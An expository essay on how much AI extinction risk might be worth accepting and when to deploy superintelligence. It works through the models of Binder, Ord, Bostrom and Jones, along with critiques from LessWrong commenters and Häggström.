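The researcher Damon Binder built a simple model of AGI deployment that compares the two. It assumes that an aligned superintelligence would secure humanity's future, that a misaligned one would cause extinction, and that only the chance of success matters. Let *m* be the annual background risk of extinction, and *p* the chance that a system deployed now would be aligned. Safety research makes *p* rise over time.

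If we deploy after *t* years, our overall chance of success is *S* × *p*, where *S* is the probability that humanity survives the wait and *p* is the chance of alignment. Background risk reduces *S* at a rate of *mS* per year. If *p* is rising by *p*′ per year, the overall chance changes at a rate of *S* × (*p*′ − *mp*). Waiting helps as long as *p*′/*p*, the proportional yearly improvement in the chance of alignment, is greater than the background risk *m*. We should deploy when it has fallen to *m*.

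For example, suppose that the background risk is 0.1 per cent per year and that research cuts the risk from deployment by about a tenth each year. We should stop waiting when the risk from deployment is about 1 per cent. Another year of research would reduce it to 0.9 per cent, but humanity would face a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction during that year, so there would be nothing to gain. If the risk from deployment is 20 per cent today, we should wait about thirty years.

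| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk from deployment | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 7.4% | 92% |
| 30 | 97% | 1.0% | 96% |
| 50 | 95% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | almost none | 90% |
| 250 | 78% | almost none | 78% |

In this example, waiting 250 years is worse than taking the 20 per cent gamble immediately. But deploying twenty years too early loses about four percentage points, compared with only one for deploying twenty years too late, so someone unsure of the best date should lean towards waiting.

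The acceptable risk from deployment is higher if the world is more dangerous or safety research is slower. It is about 3 per cent if the background risk is 0.3 per cent per year, and nearly 5 per cent if the background risk is 0.1 per cent per year but research cuts the deployment risk by only 2 per cent each year. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, we should eventually deploy even a very dangerous system, because waiting for ever would guarantee extinction.

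These background figures are guesses, but not outlandish ones. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a risk of about 7 per cent over the next century from everything except AI, or 0.07 per cent per year.

A government that cared mainly about its own survival would accept more risk. If it thought it had a 1 per cent chance each year of being wiped out by nuclear war, it would deploy once the risk fell to about 9 per cent. Publishing a safety technique that reduced the risk from 12 to 8 per cent could then do harm, because it might persuade the government to deploy when humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was about 1 per cent.

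Binder's model assumes that safety improves with time, but progress may depend on which AI systems researchers have to work with. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early with pausing later. An early pause protects more of the development that follows. A later pause may teach us more, because stronger models can make safety research more productive, and that knowledge has less time to go out of date. But waiting means facing the earlier dangers without the benefit of a pause, and pausing may itself be more dangerous once models are stronger. A longtermist who wants ten years of delay therefore also has to decide when to use them.

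### Does progress bring the end closer?

Bostrom's figure for the lives lost per second assumes that delay does not change when the future ends. The stars burn out at the same time either way, so starting later leaves us less time to use them. Ord shows how much depends on this assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought.

He imagines all progress, including scientific, economic and moral, moving ahead by one year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps when the sun burns out, we skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher quality of the final years. But suppose progress will eventually lead to an invention that destroys us. The invention then also arrives a year earlier, and we have the same future with one year missing.

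Ord gives two formulas for this in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now and *v*₁ the value of a year at the end. Advancing progress by *t* years is worth about (*v*₁ − *v*₀) × *t* if the end date is fixed, and −*v*₀ × *t* if progress also brings the end forward. Delaying progress reverses the signs. If a year is worth 1 today and will be worth 1,000 at the end, a one-year delay loses 999 if the end date is fixed, but gains 1, an extra year like this one, if progress is what will kill us.

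Unlike these amounts, the value of avoiding extinction grows with the length of the future. Suppose humanity would last a million years, most of them about as good as the final one. Ord calculates that advancing progress by a year would then be about as valuable as improving our chance of survival by one in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

Ord describes himself as an advocate for progress and does not claim that advancing it is bad. Faster progress in defensive technology or collective wisdom could make us safer. He also notes that skipping a year might let us avoid that year's risk, which could make the advance worthwhile even if all later dangers came sooner. The same consideration limits how long we should wait in Binder's model.

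### Can we rely on such a long future?

Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that humanity can expect to last an extremely long time if it survives the present dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much reducing existential risk is worth if the danger stays high. Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports the surprising result that the case for reducing risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

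Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction every century, forever, and every century is about equally good. If we survive this century, we can expect to survive four more, so about five centuries are at stake. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that, or five years. If the risk were only 1 per cent per century, the same reduction would be worth a hundred years, which is still far less than ten million.

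Longtermists usually answer that the danger is temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a "time of perils" in which civilisation will either become secure or perish. Binder's model similarly assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends the background risk. Anyone who doubts that humanity will ever become that safe has much less reason to accept a long delay for a small improvement in our chances.

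Another objection is that the far future is too unpredictable for us to influence. Most of what we do may have no effect in a million years. Extinction is an exception, because nobody could undo it. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if nothing else had lasting effects, we should maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. Preventing an AI takeover might then hardly matter, since a civilisation of AIs could outlast us.

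But they do not think that the effects of everything else would fade over time. An AGI that could copy itself and check its goals against stored backups might enforce the same constitution indefinitely, and settlers might be able to defend a star system against much stronger attackers. They consider it at least as likely that some values or institutions will become permanent this century as that humanity will go extinct.

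It is harder to know which actions would reduce the risk. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary asks whether we should stop AI or keep developing it, hoping to solve alignment before someone reckless builds a badly aligned system. The enormous value of the future does not help us choose, because a pause that gave less careful developers the lead and raised the risk by one percentage point would do as much harm as a successful pause would do good.

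Someone who thinks tiny probabilities should not dominate our decisions can refuse a fifty-year pause that would lower the risk by one in twenty million, even though the pause is worthwhile by Bostrom's arithmetic. That view gives little reason to refuse a pause that would lower the risk by a whole percentage point, since people routinely take precautions against dangers of that size.

Accepting a limit on how good the future can be is one way to stop tiny chances of enormous benefits from dominating decisions. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this works, partly because the value of an action would then depend on how well things had gone for ancient societies or distant aliens. But such a limit would give longtermists no reason to hurry, since a civilisation that started ten million years late could still reach it as long as it did not go extinct.

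## How much extinction risk would be worth taking for people alive today?

Longtermists can accept delay because most of the people they hope to benefit have not been born. People alive today have much less time, and about 170,000 of them die every day. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, each year of delay would deprive some 60 million people of the chance of a far longer life.

Bostrom noted in "Astronomical Waste" that this gives person-affecting utilitarians a reason to hurry. In February 2026, his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting if only people who already exist count. The answer depends mostly on how quickly safety research is reducing the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, these people do best to launch superintelligence once the chance of extinction has fallen to about 20 per cent.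 If it removes half, they should wait until the chance is 3 or 4 per cent.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because a player who puts down the gun goes on living, whereas we will all die anyway. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, but those chances add up, and he can expect to live only a few more months. Surgery carries a much higher risk of killing him on the day of the operation, but could give him many more years in better health.

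The first model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares only two options, never launching a superintelligence and launching one immediately, which would kill everyone at once if it went wrong. If none is launched, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would still die, mostly in accidents, but they would live another 1,400 years on average.

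If the chance of extinction is *x*, launching gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 years for never launching. Launching is therefore better as long as the risk is below about 97.1 per cent. At a 97 per cent risk it gives 42 years, and at 98 per cent it gives 28.

The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if the risk of extinction is below

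1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If the years are equally good, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 98.6 per cent.

The figure is so high because Bostrom assumes a cure for ageing. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, so that they could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It would be 67 per cent if all 60 years were also twice as good.

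Bostrom uses "risk" to mean the chance that AI causes human extinction. This may be lower than the chance that AI is misaligned, because a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive. He therefore says that the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the acceptable chance of extinction, plausibly as high as 100 per cent on these assumptions.

### How long to wait

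In practice we could also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose that launching today would carry a risk *p*₀, and that research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. After *t* years, the risk *p* is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the rate of improvement. (If research removes 10 per cent a year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.) Someone alive today has a chance e^(−*m*₀*t*) of living to see the launch. If the years before and after are equally good, their expected remaining lifespan is

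(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of reaching the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

To find the best launch date, we differentiate this with respect to *t* and set the result to zero. After cancelling the common factors, we get

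*m*₁ + *rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*).

The left side is the benefit of waiting slightly longer, which is some extra ordinary life (*m*₁) and a safer launch (*rp*). The right side is the cost, which is the chance of dying just before a launch that would have succeeded. As research lowers *p*, the benefit shrinks and the cost grows. They are equal when

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already below this threshold, people alive today do best to launch immediately. Otherwise, the best waiting time is

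*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

For example, suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and research removes a tenth of it each year. The threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 per cent. The risk falls to that level after ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 = 9.4 years, which matches the figure in Bostrom's table.

| Years of waiting | Chance of living to see the launch | Risk at launch | Expected remaining years of life |
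|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| 20 | 61% | 6% | 813 |
| 50 | 29% | 0.3% | 429 |

Waiting 50 years would make the launch very safe, but most people alive today would die before it happened. The 1,400-year lifespan assumed after a successful launch hardly affects the best timing. If people became immortal instead, the best wait would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

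This rule is almost the same as Binder's in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which gave a threshold of about 1 per cent when the background risk of extinction was 0.1 per cent a year. Bostrom instead uses background mortality, which is 25 times as high, so the threshold rises to 19 per cent.

### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

The table below gives the best waiting times for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The figures are Bostrom's, except for the 31 years in the second row. He prints 14.3 there, the same as in the neighbouring cell, but his formula gives 31.4, so the 14.3 is probably a misprint.

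| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

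The threshold for acceptable risk is low when progress in reducing the risk is very fast, but the risk soon falls below it. If progress is very slow, waiting barely lowers the risk, and people die in the meantime. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its current level each year, waiting a year would lower it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people would die before they could benefit.

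The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, and even these are fairly short unless the starting risk is very high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, no steady rate of progress makes it worth waiting as long as ten years. With no progress, the risk is worth taking only if it is below 97 per cent.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year, but many people care less about benefits the further off they are. Bostrom therefore tries discounting future years of life by 3 per cent annually, in addition to accounting for the chance of not living to see them. At that rate, the 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 years today and the ordinary 40-year life is worth 18, so the longer life is less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, rather than 35 times as valuable.

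Each row of the next table adds one assumption to those above it. The waiting times are Bostrom's and assume that research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. The limits below the first row are calculated from his assumptions.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait, starting risk 20% | Best wait, starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
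| Future years discounted by 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 97 per cent to 44. It affects waiting times much more when safety research is slow than when it is going well. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and 1 per cent progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With 0.1 per cent progress, the best choice is to wait 142 years, which for people alive today amounts to never launching, because under ordinary conditions they would all be dead by then.

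The better life would be after the launch, the stronger the reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. With 3 per cent discounting and 10 per cent safety progress, the risk threshold for launching immediately cannot exceed about 34 per cent, however good life would be afterwards. At higher risks, the improvement in people's chance of reaching that life from another year of research outweighs the harm of the delay.

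The quality of life after a launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life is no better than it is now, someone who cares less about distant years has less to gain from a long life and should wait longer. But if life is much better, that person wants it to start soon. In Bostrom's example with a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when life after the launch is as good as it is now. When life is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

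The last row of the table accounts for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though their life expectancy would be the same. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. He finds that this adjustment delays the launch somewhat but doesn't change the overall pattern.

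These estimates may understate how cautious people are about a gamble like this. Someone as cautious as the estimates imply would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that too. The studies also concern lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about how much anyone would risk for a thousand extra years.

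### The old, the sick and the poor

Using an average remaining lifespan of 40 years hides a conflict of interest between people with shorter and longer life expectancies. In the life-years model, with a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent progress, someone who can expect to live another 10 years should want to wait only about four months, while someone who can expect another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years.

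Sick people are in a similar position to the old. Poor and miserable people also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, a view called prioritarianism, should therefore favour an earlier launch than his other models suggest. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

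Bostrom rejects one view about lifespan that would favour waiting, which he calls the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. A failed launch would then harm the young most, while the old would gain little even if it succeeded. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

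The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but we can't tell from it whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for the chance. Bostrom considers concern for relatives separately and expects its effects roughly to cancel out, since old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

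Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and even use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

His more elaborate model therefore divides time into the period before AGI is available and the pause, if any, between then and full deployment. In a typical scenario, research during the pause reduces risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months. The rate then drops to 5 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent after that. If the risk is 50 per cent when AGI arrives, it falls to 35 per cent after the first phase and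 26 per cent after the second, but five more years would only reduce it to 20 per cent.

With the same discounting, quality of life and risk aversion as before, the best choice in this case is to pause for about 16 months and then launch at a 26 per cent risk. The best pause is under four months if the risk is 5 per cent when AGI arrives, and just over six years if it is 80 per cent or more.

Many of the pauses in Bostrom's results end exactly when he assumes that progress slows down, so they are short partly because of the schedule he chose. He gives reasons for that schedule but no data. If progress continued at 25 per cent a year instead of dropping to 5 per cent, the best pause in the 50 per cent case would be about five years rather than 16 months.

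The burst of progress also gives people a reason to reach AGI sooner, so that researchers can start working on the real system. This is the "swift to harbor" part of Bostrom's slogan. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, an AGI launched today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and research in the meantime removes 5 per cent of the risk each year. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to wait 11 months after AGI arrives before launching it, when the risk will be about 10 per cent. But if people could have AGI today, the best plan would be to take it and launch it after 16 months, at a 26 per cent risk. They would accept this much greater risk of extinction mainly because about 40 per cent of them would otherwise die during the 20 years.

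Bostrom thinks AGI's arrival date is harder to influence than the pause, because the date depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He also thinks a small change in the pause would probably matter more. He suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to slow down.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. In this version, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers run a test each time they remove another fifth of it. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

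Instead of fixing a launch date, people can now launch early if the system keeps passing tests and hold back if it keeps failing them. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off with the tests in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4 per cent, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

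### If medicine cured ageing first

The case for hurrying weakens if people can survive the wait. If doctors cured ageing without AGI and brought the death rate down to 1/1,400 a year, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁ in the model that counts only years of life, and the threshold (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) would be zero. Superintelligence could then no longer lengthen anyone's life, so no risk of extinction would be worth taking.

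In the fuller model, superintelligence would still make life better, and impatient people would not want to wait forever. If AGI is available now with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause grows from 16 months to about six years at a 3 per cent discount rate, and to 15 years at 1.5 per cent. With an 80 per cent risk, it grows from six years to 18 years at the higher rate and 34 at the lower. The increase is modest at the higher rate because impatience then matters more than the chance of dying.

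People might have reason to wait even before they have the cure. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Most people alive today could then expect to live another 50 years, so it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk from AI would be minimal. Waiting that long would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

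Several commenters on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, complained that he never estimates how likely such a cure is. This is a serious gap, since the possibility could change his answer by decades. Others asked about cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If cryonics works, someone who dies during a pause might still benefit from the superintelligence that comes later.

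Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile for existing people. He thought there was a decent chance that present preservation methods already work, but noted that hardly anyone signs up. Progress against ageing has been slow, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he considered this another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He wrote that the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly if we could make ourselves safe both as individuals and as a civilisation.

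A higher death rate would shorten the best pause. Systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or start a major war, and Bostrom thinks that a sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be a rise than a fall. If the death rate doubled when AGI became available, the best pause in the 80 per cent case would fall from six years to less than three.

### Is a 97 per cent risk acceptable?

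The 97 per cent limit attracted the most attention. Bostrom has said that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk "acceptable" based on his first model, because the model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy up to that level of risk. He introduced the later models because the first ignores many other considerations.

One LessWrong commenter objected that Bostrom's first model gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance of extinction and to a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The scores match because Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. Nearly everyone would find the plan monstrous, yet it seems better than the gamble in one respect, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

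Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He also pointed out that the plan would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which egalitarians would dislike. These are fair replies to the charge that he must endorse mass killing, but they do not answer the point about rebuilding, which applies equally to the later models with their lower risks. In the example with a 9.4-year wait, a 19 per cent chance of losing everyone counts the same as the certain loss of 19 per cent of people, although only the first could end human history.

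Another commenter complained that Bostrom leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. His models count extinction as zero further years of life, and no outcome can score lower. If a launch might instead lead to 1,400 years of life as bad as a good life is good, each percentage point of that risk would cancel a percentage point of the chance of success.

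### Grandchildren and the survival of humanity

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than years of good life for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. He thought Bostrom had left the patient's wishes out of the surgery analogy and handed the decision to a utilitarian planner.

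Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still find it useful to have someone set out the tradeoffs. He repeated that concern for children and concern for parents support opposite conclusions. He said that not wanting the world to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

That last reply is a large concession. Someone with a person-affecting view can count living people's desire for humanity to survive without giving any weight to people who may never exist, and even a modest desire makes a large difference to how long they could wait. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example above, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19 per cent to about 6.

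It is harder to say whether most people have such a desire. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that they do, pointing to governments that plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for hundreds of years. He was confident that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until death. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the present population than on such precautions, and often leave their successors with heavy debts. Another commenter cited survey research in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way.

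Both sides could be right. People may care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care enough to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. The evidence about government spending does not rule this out.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would recognise their own preferences in Bostrom's calculations. If you asked them what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects that most would think the question was crazy and not name a figure.

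Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which he finds shockingly elitist. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds a superintelligence, though he does not demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient can refuse an operation, but a 20-year-old who would rather wait cannot opt out of the launch.

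### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom helped found the study of existential risk by counting the people who might live in the far future, but here he leaves them out. Häggström finds this hard to forgive. He accepts that Bostrom is open about the restriction, but accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim while being able to retreat to a modest one when challenged. If anyone objected that the conclusion was reckless, Bostrom could say he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is also responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

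Habryka more harshly compared adopting a person-affecting view to asking what someone should do if they wanted to avoid death and did not mind killing others to do so, a goal he called "deeply sociopathic". The comparison is unfair in one way, because Bostrom's models count the interests of eight billion people, not just those of the person deciding.

Habryka made a better argument about earlier generations. Suppose that people in the Middle Ages had been offered a potion with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. Their life expectancy would have risen to 70 years, so by the standard of Bostrom's first model they should have drunk it, and we would almost certainly not exist. Discounting later years of life because people are impatient would change that conclusion, but impatience seems to explain little of what is wrong with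 drinking the potion.

Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that he would not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and compares it to a group of members in a "moral parliament", where different ethical theories share influence over a decision. Philosophers often work out the implications of a theory they do not fully accept, and his own earlier papers did this for the impersonal view.

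Habryka accepted the value of such exercises but complained that Bostrom kept leaving out the "if". The complaint has some basis. In his conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without adding that this depends on whose interests count. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, but in the LessWrong version this "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits his models better, because under some of their assumptions the best choice is to wait decades or never launch.

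### Will people quote it as an argument for speed?

Kulveit predicted that people would remember the surgery metaphor and "swift to harbor", and forget the assumptions. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said it was also true of much of his other work. He wrote that he had no particular talent for staying "on message" and suspected that trying much harder would destroy whatever value his work had.

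Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and says the thought of policymakers getting hold of it gives him nightmares. He worries especially about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who he fears is already strongly motivated to press ahead. He cites, as an example of Bostrom's recklessness, cases where immediate launch is best even at a 95 per cent risk. In the life-years model, such cases arise only when safety research is making no progress, or almost none. With 10 per cent progress, the best wait is more than 15 years, and with 3 per cent discounting and no progress, it is best never to launch.

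Bostrom attaches many disclaimers to his analysis. He sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, though he thinks they matter. He treats the launch as a single event, though deployment would probably be gradual. He also assumes that someone can choose the date, but nobody has full control, and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions" and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had also planned to cover the impersonal side of the question, but left it out for length and says he may never write it.

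## Does the answer change if the gain is wealth instead of longer life?

Yes, the acceptable risk of extinction is usually much lower if the gain is only wealth. If AI made people much richer without helping them live longer, economists' models mostly put the acceptable risk at a few per cent or less. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would be 25 per cent or more. The exception is people who value each doubling of income as much as the last, who could rationally take a one-in-three chance of extinction for wealth alone.

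The economists who built these models speak for neither longtermism nor transhumanism. Charles Jones of Stanford mainly studies economic growth. Longtermist organisations helped fund Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's work, but its argument applies even to a society that cares little about the distant future.

### Why extra money loses value

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a social planner who decides for everybody and wants to maximise their total expected welfare. The planner can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, a risk Jones made up to illustrate the tradeoff. The planner has to decide how long to run the AI.

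One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption (10 per cent growth divided by 1 per cent risk). In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual official estimates, or six years of average consumption, so the planner should start. But as people get richer, they have less use for extra money and will give up more consumption for another year of life. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the limit would be five years of consumption, and the planner should never start.

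How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly money loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for the welfare a person gets from a year of life:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and γ measures both how fast extra consumption loses value and aversion to risk. The constant *ū* is set so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. Welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better.

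With logarithmic utility, a year of life becomes worth ten times a person's annual consumption only after consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with about a one in three chance of extinction over that time. When γ is 2, the ratio is 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten once consumption has risen by 57 per cent. The planner should then stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, the total risk is 2 per cent.

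People would therefore disagree about the gamble even if they agreed about the danger. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, Jones points out that an extra thousand dollars matters more to the poor, who may be more willing to accept the risk. He also worries that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate much more risk than the average person.

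### A threshold worked by hand

Jones then has the planner make a permanent choice between deploying AI, which kills everyone immediately if it goes wrong, and never deploying it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
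|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The figure of 4.9 per cent comes from comparing the value of future welfare under 2 per cent and 10 per cent growth. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births, and mortality adds another 1 per cent. At this combined rate of 2 per cent, a permanent flow of 7 units of welfare a year is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Actual welfare falls short of 7 by 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so the shortfall shrinks as people grow richer. With 2 per cent growth, it reduces the total by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. With 10 per cent growth, it reduces the total by only 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The planner should deploy AI if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the risk has to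 be below 4.9 per cent.

If AI also halves the death rate, the combined rate falls to 1.5 per cent. The permanent flow is then worth 466.7, and subtracting 8.7 for the shortfall leaves 458. The acceptable risk rises to 1 − 325/458, or 29 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives, since the same calculation would give 26 per cent if AI halved the death rate but did not raise growth.

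Jones attributes the difference to longer life and extinction risk being "in the same units". Suppose an AI adds 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk to everyone's yearly chance of dying, but cures enough disease to cut the ordinary death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5. Each person's yearly chance of dying falls from 1 per cent to 0.8. Whether cancer or AI kills them makes no difference to their life expectancy. Wealth can compensate for a risk of death only by making the remaining years better, and when γ is 2 or more, it can't make them much better.

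Jones's reasoning is the same as in Bostrom's life-expectancy model. Bostrom's limit was much higher because he assumed a 35-fold gain in lifespan, while Jones assumes only a doubling. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower his thresholds.

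Transhumanists have reason to question the ceiling on welfare. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* reports Trammell's objection that the ceiling may rise over time as new products appear. A person with unlimited money can probably live better today than a thousand years ago. Enhancement could raise the ceiling much further. If AI improved people's minds and moods enough to double it from 7 to 14, the acceptable risk in the worked example would rise from 4.9 to 53 per cent, with no gain in lifespan. A low risk threshold for gains in wealth therefore assumes that the people who get richer are much like us.

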